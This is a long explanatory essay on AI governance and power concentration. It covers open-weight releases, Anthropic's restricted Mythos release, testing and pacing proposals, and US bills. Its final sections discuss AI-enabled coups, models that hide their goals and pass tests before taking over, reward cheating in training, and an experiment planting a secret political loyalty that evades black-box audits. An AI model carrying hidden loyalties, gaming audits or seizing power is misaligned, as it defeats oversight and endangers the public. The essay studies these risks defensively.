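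Amodei answered in a post published by Anthropic on July 27 that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. Amodei argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition without stopping criminals or hostile governments. Amodei asked instead for tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

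Amodei's main fear was also about concentrated power, specifically that an authoritarian government might use superior AI to gain permanent military dominance or to repress its own people. The most dangerous model for that purpose might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services. Misuse and misalignment were his second concern, and here he disagreed with the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccinating the population would take years even if all went well.

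Critics doubted Anthropic's motives. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business model. Others found it odd for Anthropic to complain that competitors trained on its outputs, since it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The law firm Mishcon de Reya objected that Anthropic sells to the US government and its defence agencies, so its worry is about the wrong state having AI. The firm wrote that this might be good American policy but was not a safety argument.

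Chip controls and action on distillation would both slow the Chinese companies that make the best open models. Americans would be free to use those models, but the models would be further behind the frontier. By Raschka's figures, anyone who had to switch to the best American open model would be about six months behind the frontier instead of about three.

The effect of mandatory tests on open models would depend on whether testers removed a model's safeguards first. If testers left the safeguards in place, an open model and a closed one could both pass. If they removed any safeguards that a user could remove, a closed model with dangerous abilities might pass while an open one with the same abilities failed. The second test is more realistic, and above a certain level of capability it would amount to the ban that Amodei says Anthropic doesn't want. Amodei would answer that the result should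 depend on evidence about each model. He also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules. If developers could confine dangerous skills to one part of a model and leave that part out of the release, capable open models might still pass.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large cyberattacks more likely, so it gave access only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

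Anthropic (2026) named eleven partners besides itself: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Roughly 50 organisations had access at first and used the model to search their own code for weaknesses. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that the company was inviting about 150 more organisations.

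Outside the company, the programmer Simon Willison supported the choice on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison 2026). His reasons were that the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that the software industry needed time to prepare. Uren argued in June that the debate had become moot because open models were catching up. In Uren's view, governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has such a model on a desktop computer, and put more effort into fixing their own systems than into guardrails and export bans.

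These views can be reconciled. If open models stay six to seven months behind on hacking, as Epoch AI found in October, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview should appear in October or November 2026. A restriction that gives defenders half a year is useful if they use it to repair software, as Anthropic's partners did. But AISI cautions that Mythos Preview was one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured, and that earlier gaps don't show how quickly open models will match a jump of that size.

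Anthropic chose the partners, which is what matters most for power concentration, and most of those it named were already among the largest companies in the world. A small software firm or a foreign hospital could not search its own code with the best tool available, and had to hope that a partner would find the flaws and report them. Including the Linux Foundation helped, because many organisations rely on open-source software. Still, a private company decided whose systems to make safer first, and anyone it left out had nowhere to appeal.

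This probably did little harm, because the restriction was short, it covered one model, and the partners' main task was defensive. If a company did the same with a model that could automate most office work or AI research, its partners would gain a lead over every competitor, and six months might be long enough to make that lead permanent.

### Tiers, delays and trusted bodies

Several arrangements fall between publishing the weights and keeping a model for a few dozen partners.

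Tiered release gives different users different levels of access. Glasswing has moved toward this, and security teams can now apply for one of three tiers, all of which include Anthropic's most capable models. The original partners move into the Specialized Access tier. Verifying users deals with the problem that Uren describes, since a company that has verified a hospital's security team doesn't have to guess from the wording of a request whether the team is planning a crime. Verification could also have spared Hugging Face the refusals it met while investigating the July attack.

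But a developer that controls access to its model can also cut users off. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage of identity checks, because it makes repeated misuse harder. It also gives the company leverage over every customer that depends on the model. This leverage is weaker while several companies compete, since a rejected user can go to another. A centralized project would have no competitors, so the same access tiers would concentrate far more power. Published criteria and an outside appeals body would help in either case, provided the developer had to follow the body's decisions.

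With delayed release, the developer first offers a model through its own servers and publishes the weights later. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported on October 23 that customers could already use the model and that Moonshot promised the weights by November 4. Twelve days is long enough to notice some kinds of misuse, but far too short for most organisations to repair their software.

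A longer delay before publishing a model's weights would protect better against hacking than against biological attacks. Publishing does less damage once defenders have fixed the software flaws that the model can find. Human biology can't be fixed in the same way, and Amodei expects a defence against an engineered virus to take years, so a delay long enough to make a model with expert virology skills safe might never end. The advantage of delay over tiered access is that the public eventually gets a copy that nobody can take back. This would be most useful if the developer had to publish by a fixed date unless it could show a specific danger, because otherwise it could keep postponing the release.

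A third possibility is to give the full weights to several trusted bodies, such as government testing institutes, universities and laboratories in allied countries. They could then look for misalignment and secret loyalties in ways that the developer's interface doesn't allow, without needing the company's permission each time. By contrast, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident worked on OpenAI's premises on dates that OpenAI set.

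Such bodies would check the developer more than they would share its power. Ordinary people would gain no new abilities, and the bodies would need a lot of compute to do anything beyond testing. Their independence matters more than their number. AISI answers to the British government, and CAISI, its American counterpart, answers to the US government. If a president tried to use AI to stay in office illegally, a British institute or a private university would be a more dependable check than an American agency.

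Each extra copy of a model's weights gives thieves another target. By the standard Hendrycks and colleagues set, the risk is tolerable if the weights are kept from terrorists and disloyal insiders, even if the world's best spies could steal them. Half a dozen well-guarded laboratories could plausibly meet that standard, but hundreds of companies could not.

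## Licences, mandatory tests and agreed slowdowns

Anthropic itself chose which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview. Under a licensing or testing law, a government would make that kind of choice, while in an agreed slowdown the developers would jointly decide how fast to develop AI. Such measures could concentrate power by protecting today's leading companies from newer competitors, or by giving a government a way to act against companies it dislikes.

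Dario Amodei's proposals of 2026 raise both problems. Amodei runs one of the leading companies and is asking for more government power over it.

### Amodei's tests and pacing plan

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground unsafe aircraft, and he wants the government to have a similar power over AI. A qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release.

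The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei would limit the blocking power to the four risks. He also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but doesn't specify what that protection would be.

In the June plan, Amodei writes about blocking deployment and release, which might still let a company use a blocked model in its own research. If the model was dangerous because it could automate AI research, the company's staff would keep that ability while everyone else went without it. The block would then make access to the strongest AI less equal and do little about a takeover that began inside the company.

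Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, goes some way towards closing this gap. Its plan has three steps:

- Embedded evaluators. Outside experts, from organisations such as METR, would work inside each frontier company with access much like an employee's. They would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished models, check whether it keeps its safety promises, and report incidents. Anthropic has committed to this step on its own, and Amodei wants governments to require it of other frontier companies.
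- Coordination among democracies. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need help from governments, because competition law restricts what rival companies may agree.
- Global coordination. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify that the other was complying.

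Amodei's other reason for the plan, besides the Hugging Face incident, is that AI systems have begun to do much of the work of building their successors. He thinks this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. Pacing would not mean halting training. Amodei believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now study dangerous behaviour in real models. In 2023, when others proposed a pause, the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

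### What rules cost small companies

Safety rules tend to favour large companies because much of the cost of complying is fixed. Suppose tests, audits and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2 per cent of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion, but 10 per cent of the budget of one that spends $200 million. Amodei warns, from Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary rules, that 95 per cent of compliance effort could easily go to requirements of little value.

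European privacy law provides some evidence on how large this effect can be. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how businesses handle personal data. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied its effects in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). They followed more than 27,000 popular websites and recorded which outside companies supplied each site with services such as advertising and visitor statistics.

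A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15 per cent fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent. Most of the increase came from suppliers owned by Google and Facebook. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely.

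The law also seems to have discouraged newcomers. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, a 2022 paper, Rebecca Janssen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. They estimated that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. This suggests that a rule can keep out potential competitors who never complain about it, but it doesn't show that the app market became more concentrated, since many apps have hardly any users.

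The 17 per cent figure is a poor guide to how much AI rules would concentrate the market. The GDPR applies to a huge number of ordinary businesses, while Amodei's tests would apply only above a compute threshold. A start-up below the threshold would pay nothing, and the cost would be tiny for a company that already spends billions on training. The companies most at risk would be those just above the threshold, including the next one trying to reach the frontier. Their number would grow if regulators had to keep lowering the threshold as training became more efficient.

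Two features of the European case probably do carry over to AI. Customers preferred large suppliers when the law made a wrong choice risky, and a hospital or bank might prefer an AI developer with a long record of passed tests. Concentration also lasted longest where regulators paid most attention. A government that took AI takeover seriously would enforce its rules strictly, so it should expect more lasting concentration than the European average.

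The aviation comparison raises a different worry, regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020, a US House of Representatives committee concluded that delegating this work had created conflicts of interest and weakened the FAA's oversight. Flying remained very safe by most standards, so a partly captured regulator can still do a lot of good. But AI regulators would depend even more on the expertise of the companies they regulate, because few people outside AI companies have worked on a frontier model.

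Some of this dependence is already visible in Washington. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) cites a report that the White House had shown its draft safety standards to the frontier companies and was collecting their comments. At the end of July, there was no public draft for anyone else to comment on.

### Slowing down without changing places

A slowdown can also protect the leading companies by keeping the ranking the same. Suppose company A scores 100 on some scale of AI ability, company B scores 95, and each gains 10 points a year, which puts B six months behind. If both agree to gain only 5 points a year, B will still be 5 points behind but will need a full year to reach A's present level.

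A ceiling, unlike a speed limit, would eliminate A's lead. If neither company could go above 110, A would reach the ceiling in one year and B would catch up six months later. Amodei's plan is closer to a speed limit. He writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a promise that is more attractive to a company in the lead than to one trying to catch up.

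But without a slowdown, the gap between A and B might grow. If A's models began to automate its research, A might gain 20 points a year while B still gained 10. After a year, A would be 15 points ahead instead of 5. An agreement that held the gap at 5 points would leave power more evenly spread than free competition would. Anyone who shares Amodei's view that AI has started to speed up its own development therefore has less reason to worry about frozen rankings than someone who expects ordinary competition to continue.

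An agreement that restrained only the most capable models could also help the followers catch up. The leaders would have less reason to sign it, and the followers might be less careful, a problem Graham and Wiener would call an offset.

Companies that meet to discuss safety can also use the meetings to protect their business. Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which helps members share safety information. No start-ups or smaller companies are members. If a group like this set limits on AI progress, the companies most likely to be hurt by those limits would have no vote.

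### The power to block a model

An official could favour one company by delaying its competitors' models, without rejecting any of them. If an office cleared a friendly company's model in 30 days and a critic's in 120, the critic would lose 90 days, about the same as the gap between the best open model and the best closed ones in December 2026.

The more serious danger is that a company, to avoid such treatment, might give a president's staff early access to its models, drop a contract with an opposition group, or agree to make its models secretly loyal to the president. A law meant to protect people from misaligned AI would then have helped the president gain control of AI that worked as instructed.

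This is a reasonable fear in the US, where relations between AI companies and the president are personal as well as commercial. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. Basu, by contrast, describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman". This explains why a company on bad terms with a president might not trust the president's appointees to judge its models, though it doesn't show that officials have treated either company unfairly.

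Limiting the grounds for a block to four technical risks would help, though judgements about "loss of control" still leave officials considerable discretion. Other protections could include published pass marks, a deadline for each decision, and a right of appeal to a court. Automatic approval at the deadline would prevent officials from blocking a model by delay, but it might also let a dangerous model through because the testers were short of staff.

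Amodei also proposes some checks on the state. Anyone facing an adverse government action would have a right to AI advice at least as capable as the AI the government was using in that action. The government could not use fully autonomous weapons inside the country. These checks would limit what a president could achieve by capturing the testing regime, though Amodei doesn't present them as part of it. He writes that AI may soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

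A new blocking power should also be compared with the powers governments already have. In the summer of 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to take two models offline for nearly three weeks, even though the US had no AI licensing law. A law that set narrow grounds for blocking and allowed appeals could leave the executive with less discretion than it has now, but only if it replaced the older powers. If Congress kept those powers and added a new one, the president would have one more way to pressure a company.

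### Who should set the pace?

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responds to Amodei's September essay. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, grants that Amodei is probably sincere and is right that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic is ahead in the race and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf thinks all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and he expects the company to revise them if they get in its way.

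Embedded evaluators are Karpf's main example. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but banks accept those supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators invited by a company have no such backing. Karpf also asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and evaluators earning a fifth of that would be tempted to apply for one. If they earned as much as the staff, the money would probably come from people with a stake in the company.

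Karpf thinks the result would look less like modern bank supervision than like Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic and is not meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has there.

The best reply is that Amodei also wants governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory for other frontier companies, and the June essay proposes letting the government block models, including Anthropic's. Anthropic has also recommended a compute threshold that one of its founders expects to affect the company more than most developers. A voluntary first step can begin immediately, while Congress may take years to pass a law. Even weak access can produce useful evidence. OpenAI set the terms when it let outside investigators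 examine the Hugging Face incident, but they published embarrassing findings that no outsider could have discovered without access.

This reply answers the charge that Amodei wants no outside authority, but evaluators are still weakest when a company most wants to ignore them. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor was pulling ahead. Karpf's objection would be much weaker if a public body chose the evaluators and paid them from a levy on all developers, and if they could publish their findings without the company's consent. It would also help if evaluators had to wait before joining a company they had examined. These changes would move authority from the companies to the government, so protections against political favouritism would become more important.

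OpenAI has also rejected company control, at least in principle. In its blueprint for a federal framework, it argues that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI, rather than any single lab, company or special interest group.

### Four texts and who would decide

Four other American texts show how differently lawmakers, companies and the White House would divide this authority.

The first is a bill to relax antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Members of both parties introduced it in July 2026. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) presents it mainly as a defence against foreign companies that copy American models. But the text, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would also let two or more companies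 agree to delay or limit the development, training, release or use of AI, if their aim was to reduce certain security risks, including AI that escapes human oversight and AI that improves itself.

Before they began, the companies would have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. They would not need approval. The government would have to keep the notice secret from the public. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any purpose other than addressing the risk was insubstantial.

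Schiff's office lists price-fixing, market division, boycotts and monopolisation among the things that would stay illegal in a one-page summary of the bill. But the bill's clause ruling these out refers only to the sharing of information and assistance, and doesn't mention agreements to delay or limit AI. Companies that fixed prices would still struggle to prove that safety was their only real purpose. The case of a boycott is less clear, because several leading developers might sincerely believe that a smaller company was too careless to have access to their models.

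The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the agreement was likely to increase the security risks overall. An agreement that passed both tests could continue even if it left three companies in control of frontier AI. Competitors could still sue, but secret notices would make it hard for them to find out what the companies had agreed.

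Opinions differ on whether companies need an antitrust exemption. Just Security points out that official advice on whether a joint project is legal often takes months, which is too slow in an emergency. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Requiring the Justice Department's approval, publishing each agreement once secrecy was no longer necessary, and setting an expiry date would make an exemption harder to abuse without preventing a slowdown.

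The second text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies signed on September 29. According to Mascellino, it calls for each company to monitor its own models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and report to an independent board committee. The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

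Authority under the accord therefore stays with the companies. An auditor can report a dangerous model to the board committee but can't stop its release. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's safeguards and then certify them. Desai also warns against making audits so expensive that smaller companies can't take part. The gaps in the accord's rules are real, though Desai runs a company that sells such audits and could benefit from stricter rules about who may do them.

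The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Trump said in September that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but didn't say who would be on it. Such a board could move a great deal of authority to the president, particularly if he could dismiss its members.

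Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, would give judges a larger role. The Next Web reported that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was too imprecise and promised to rewrite it. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its earlier framework, had called for any override to be "surgical".

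The draft protects companies from political favouritism better than the June essay does, because a president's appointees would have to persuade a judge. But it makes a dangerous model harder to stop. Misalignment may show up first as a pattern of small deceptions, and a government might struggle to prove from those that a catastrophe was imminent. Because evaluators would be unlicensed, a developer could also pick lenient ones to provide the evidence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

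The last of the four is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence. Like any halt without exemptions, a ban would stop the leader from extending its lead. But it would need a definition of superintelligence, and whoever applied it would have some of the same discretion as a licensing office. An American ban would also leave foreign developers free to continue, unless other countries joined an internationally enforced halt.

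| Text | Who decides whether to hold back a model | Who could overrule them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Antitrust bill | Two or more companies acting together | A court, if the attorney general or a private party sues |
| White House Accord | Each company | Nobody, under the accord itself |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer, unless the government goes to court | A judge |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Congress, for superintelligence | A later Congress |

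In the first two cases, much depends on who controls the companies. Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, dated October 26, 2026, shows that a few people can hold that control. Fortune reported that a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. The company's seven co-founders, including Amodei, hold, through a holding company, a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but this would not reduce their control. Their control would end only if fewer than three of them remained in the holding company for 90 days.

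This structure could improve safety. Ordinary shareholders might punish a company for delaying a profitable model, but Anthropic's could not force it to hurry. Amodei cites the trust as an example of the separation of powers that AI companies need. But the trust's powers can be changed, and the same votes that protect a cautious decision from investors would also protect a reckless or self-serving one. If Anthropic and another developer agreed to hold back a model under the antitrust bill, public shareholders could do almost nothing about the agreement, and the public might never learn of it.

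## Technical safety work and who the AI obeys

Alignment research is the technical work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. It could help concentrate power even if it makes an AI takeover less likely, because an AI system that reliably follows orders would also follow the orders of a would-be dictator. This risk may be easy to overlook because alignment research, unlike licences, chip controls and closed weights, does not take a choice away from anyone.

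### The alignment trade-off

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, turn this worry into an argument about AGI that far surpasses people. It has roughly five steps:

1. Such an AGI could dominate humanity if it tried.
2. Power is useful for almost any goal, so an AGI with goals its developers did not intend would have a reason to take power from humans.
3. An aligned AGI would have no such reason, because it pursues the goals of the people who control it.
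4. Those people may want to rule everyone else, and an AGI able to dominate humanity could make that possible.
5. A misaligned AGI would be little use to them, because they could not rely on it to carry out a long plan.

If all five steps hold, progress on alignment makes AI takeover less likely and catastrophic misuse more likely. Misuse here includes terrorist attacks as well as dictatorship, so the argument covers more than power concentration.

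Step 2 is disputed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss an objection from a 2024 paper by Sharadin that a moderate amount of power might serve most goals as well as an extreme amount, since seizing power has drawbacks. They reply that these drawbacks would be small for a vastly superior AGI, and that a goal with no limits in time or space would nearly always benefit from more power. But they accept that an AGI with limited goals might be misaligned without being very likely to take over. In that case, alignment would improve safety less while increasing misuse by the same amount.

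The philosopher Simon Friederich had earlier made a related argument about liberal democracy. Under a political leader, an AGI that always tries to do what its operators want would resemble an army that puts the leader's wishes above the constitution. Laws could limit how the leader used it, but the AGI would not resist if the leader broke them. Friederich expects the risk from misaligned AGI to fall once developers learn to align it, but thinks the danger of abuse would last, because any later operator could abuse an aligned AGI, however well the first ones behaved. Friederich would prefer an AGI that no individual can direct, and compares it to institutions such as universities and constitutional courts.

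Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object that the definition of alignment can't settle the matter, because much depends on whose goals the AGI shares. If it gave weight to everyone whose interests count, there would be no excluded group for it to harm. But they expect that, in practice, people with access to the system could often change its goals to suit themselves.

Friederich's alternative has a different problem, which is that an AGI that resisted its operators would need some goals of its own. If these clashed badly with human welfare, they could lead to the takeover that alignment researchers are trying to prevent.

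### Which techniques make misuse easier

Alignment research covers many techniques, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not expect them all to have the same effect.

| Technique | How it works | Likely effect on misuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning from feedback | People or another AI rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more common | Raises it, because whoever runs the training decides what to reward |
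| Representation engineering | Researchers change the internal activity linked to a trait such as honesty | Raises it, because the same method can make a model less honest |
| Corrigibility | Designers build a system that lets people correct its goals | Raises it, because a new controller can give the system new goals |
| Robustness | Training keeps a model's behaviour stable when it meets unfamiliar or hostile inputs | Little direct increase, and tricking the model becomes harder |
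| AI control | Developers restrict and monitor a model in case it is working against them | Possibly little or no increase |

Feedback training also teaches models to refuse harmful requests. But a small amount of further training can remove the refusals, so they offer little protection against the people who run the training. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced a method where an AI provides the feedback, acknowledges that the method could make harmful systems easier to train.

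The last two rows deserve some caution. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a model that robustly pursued a bad goal would be harder to correct. AI control is meant to get useful work out of systems that nobody fully trusts, so it might also help a plotter whose AI was misaligned.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusions speculative and examine only a few techniques. They do not recommend abandoning alignment, since reducing takeover risk may be worth the increase in misuse. They want more research into methods that prevent a takeover without giving anyone fine control over what an AI does.

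### Coups with misaligned AI

Step 5 of the argument is weaker than it looks, because plotters might rely on a misaligned AI without knowing it. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson gives the example of a president who wants a robot army. The president would be unwise to use robots known to be misaligned. But if the robots only seemed loyal, the president might stage a successful coup and later lose power to them.

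| | Plotters trust the AI | Plotters do not trust the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **AI is aligned with them** | A coup could succeed and last | They have less reason to try |
| **AI is misaligned** | A coup could succeed until the AI takes power | They have less reason to try |

Alignment research affects whether people attempt a coup mainly by changing whether they believe the AI would obey them. Davidson grants that if everyone knew alignment was unsolved, solving it would make a coup more likely. By the same reasoning, a test that exposed misalignment could prevent both a human coup and an AI takeover. If the plotters would have trusted the AI anyway, solving alignment mainly determines whether they or the AI end up in power, and some people think a human dictator could be worse than an AI.

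Daniel Filan, the interviewer, suggested another restraint. A company that gave its AI a secret loyalty would have shown that an AI can hide its goals, and might worry that the AI was deceiving the company too. Davidson was not convinced, because the company could keep some tests that it had never trained the AI to pass. But plotters would probably have to spread their AI through the army faster than its competitors, and Davidson agreed that leaders who feared misalignment might hesitate to do that.

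### Three routes to a coup and the shared remedies

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, identify three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group seize a country:

- Singular loyalty. AI systems openly obey one leader. In one of the report's scenarios, a government rushes to buy robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody has made clear which comes first.
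- Secret loyalty. A chief executive has AI workers build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models. Each generation passes it on, until models with the same allegiance run military systems.
- Exclusive access. A few people keep the best AI for weapons design, hacking and political strategy to themselves, which a single national project would make easier.

The secret-loyalty route closely resembles an AI takeover. In both cases, a model hides its real aim, passes its tests, spreads into important institutions and acts when it can win. In *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post introducing the report, one of its authors writes that the detailed scenarios carry over largely unchanged. The post names four remedies that help with both risks:

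- Alignment audits. Investigators search a model for hidden objectives, whoever or whatever caused them.
- Internal security. Different teams control different stages of training, several people review the code, and the company keeps a digital fingerprint of the weights so that it can detect tampering. This would hinder an executive, and also an AI trying to pass its own goals to its successor.
- Transparency about capabilities. Outsiders learn what a company's unreleased models can do, while there is still time to respond.
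- Monitoring. The company records what its AI systems do and reviews the records for suspicious patterns.

The emphasis differs between the two risks. Security against secret loyalties focuses on stopping people from changing the weights rather than copying them, as thieves would. Someone worried about takeover would look for AI systems running without permission, but a chief executive planning a coup would have permission, so monitors also have to examine authorised work.

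The remedies are weakest against top leaders, who might remove them. Davidson and colleagues answer that one person cannot easily cancel a contract or a legislature's oversight. They also think many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even safeguards that a determined leader could remove would prevent some coups.

In the interview, Davidson said that preventing coups and preventing AI takeover conflict mainly over whether to centralize AI development. A single project would rule out two safeguards against secret loyalties. Two independent developers could audit each other's models for them. An army could also let one company's AI operate a robot and give another company's AI the power to shut it down, so a single secret loyalty would not be enough to control the robot.

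Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also list social measures that should lower both risks, including outside risk assessments, legal liability for harm and less intense races between developers. These measures are the strongest evidence against a general trade-off, though much depends on whom the assessors answer to. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* raised, without endorsing it, the related worry that leaders might use fear of a coup to justify putting their own allies in charge of AI companies.

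### How an audit finds a hidden objective

An auditor can question a model, put it in situations where a hidden objective might affect its behaviour, examine its internal activity, or search the data and code used to train it. None of these methods requires the auditor to know where the objective came from. If a model secretly favours some outcome, it must behave differently in at least some cases, and something in its training must have caused that. Someone may have added examples that rewarded loyalty to an executive, or the developers may have accidentally rewarded cheating, as OpenAI's training did before the Hugging Face incident.

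Loyalties that someone deliberately trains into an AI are probably harder to find than goals it develops by accident. An AI with accidental goals has to work out for itself, without practice, when it is being tested and how to pass. But a person who wants a loyal AI can study the tests in advance and train a model to pass them, with help from many AI workers. Davidson therefore expects undetected secret loyalties to become possible before AIs can hide their own goals equally well.

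Developers could make this cheating harder by keeping the tests secret from the staff who train the model. They could also store a copy of the weights with a trusted outside body, which could test them again years later with better methods. An executive could not then destroy the evidence after a failed coup, and knowing this might deter them from attempting one.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how well auditors could detect a loyalty deliberately added to a model. They altered the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. If a user held extreme views that would benefit one specific politician, the altered models encouraged the user to act on those views, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

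The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the test conversations meant to trigger it. It appeared in at most 1 in 40 conversations that lacked the trigger and at most 1 in 100 that involved a different politician.

The auditors could give the models text and read the output, but could not look inside the models. Lamerton and Roger tried five techniques, including asking a model directly about its loyalties and writing the start of its answer for it. They also varied how much the auditor knew.

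| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any technique |
| --- | --- |
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The same, plus what triggers this loyalty | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties, plus which politician benefits | 17% |

Each technique had 30 attempts per model at each level. The first three levels therefore total 450 attempts on each model without a success, while the 17 per cent is only 5 successes in 30 attempts. Petri, an automated auditor, did little better. It could not reliably tell altered models from unaltered ones until it was given both the politician and the trigger, and then some unaltered models also gave answers that looked loyal.

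Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger made further versions in which loyal examples were 12.5, 6.25 or 3.125 per cent of the data, and had another AI model rate 100 random samples from each set on a scale of concern from 1 to 5. Loyal examples made up 5 of the 7 samples rated 5 in the first set, 3 of 5 in the second and 1 of 3 in the third. A hundred samples at 12.5 per cent should contain about 12 loyal ones, so the top rating probably missed more than half of them, though finding even one could be enough to start an investigation.

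The experiment used small models and a narrow loyalty, which promoted one kind of behaviour in one kind of conversation. Davidson and colleagues fear models that would secretly pursue a person's interests in flexible ways, and such loyalties might be easier or harder to detect. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more skilled attacker could disguise the training data. They did not test methods that examine a model's internals, and those might work better.

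Their results still support giving auditors much more access than conversations with the model. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to see the training data, the code and the record of changes to it. Auditors with this access would also be more likely to find the cause of an accidental goal. The audit would depend on the developer handing over complete records, and rules on access and protection for whistleblowers would matter most at that point.

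### Developer, user or published principles

An audit can show whether a model obeys someone it shouldn't, but people still have to decide whom it should obey. Three possible answers affect the risks of misaligned AI and concentrated power differently.

| The AI obeys | Effect on AI takeover | Effect on power concentration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its developer | Lowers the risk if the developer can correct mistakes quickly | Raises the risk most, because a few executives direct every copy |
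| Its user, within the law | Lowers the risk if the AI reliably refuses illegal acts | Spreads power among users, but leaves legal routes to a coup open |
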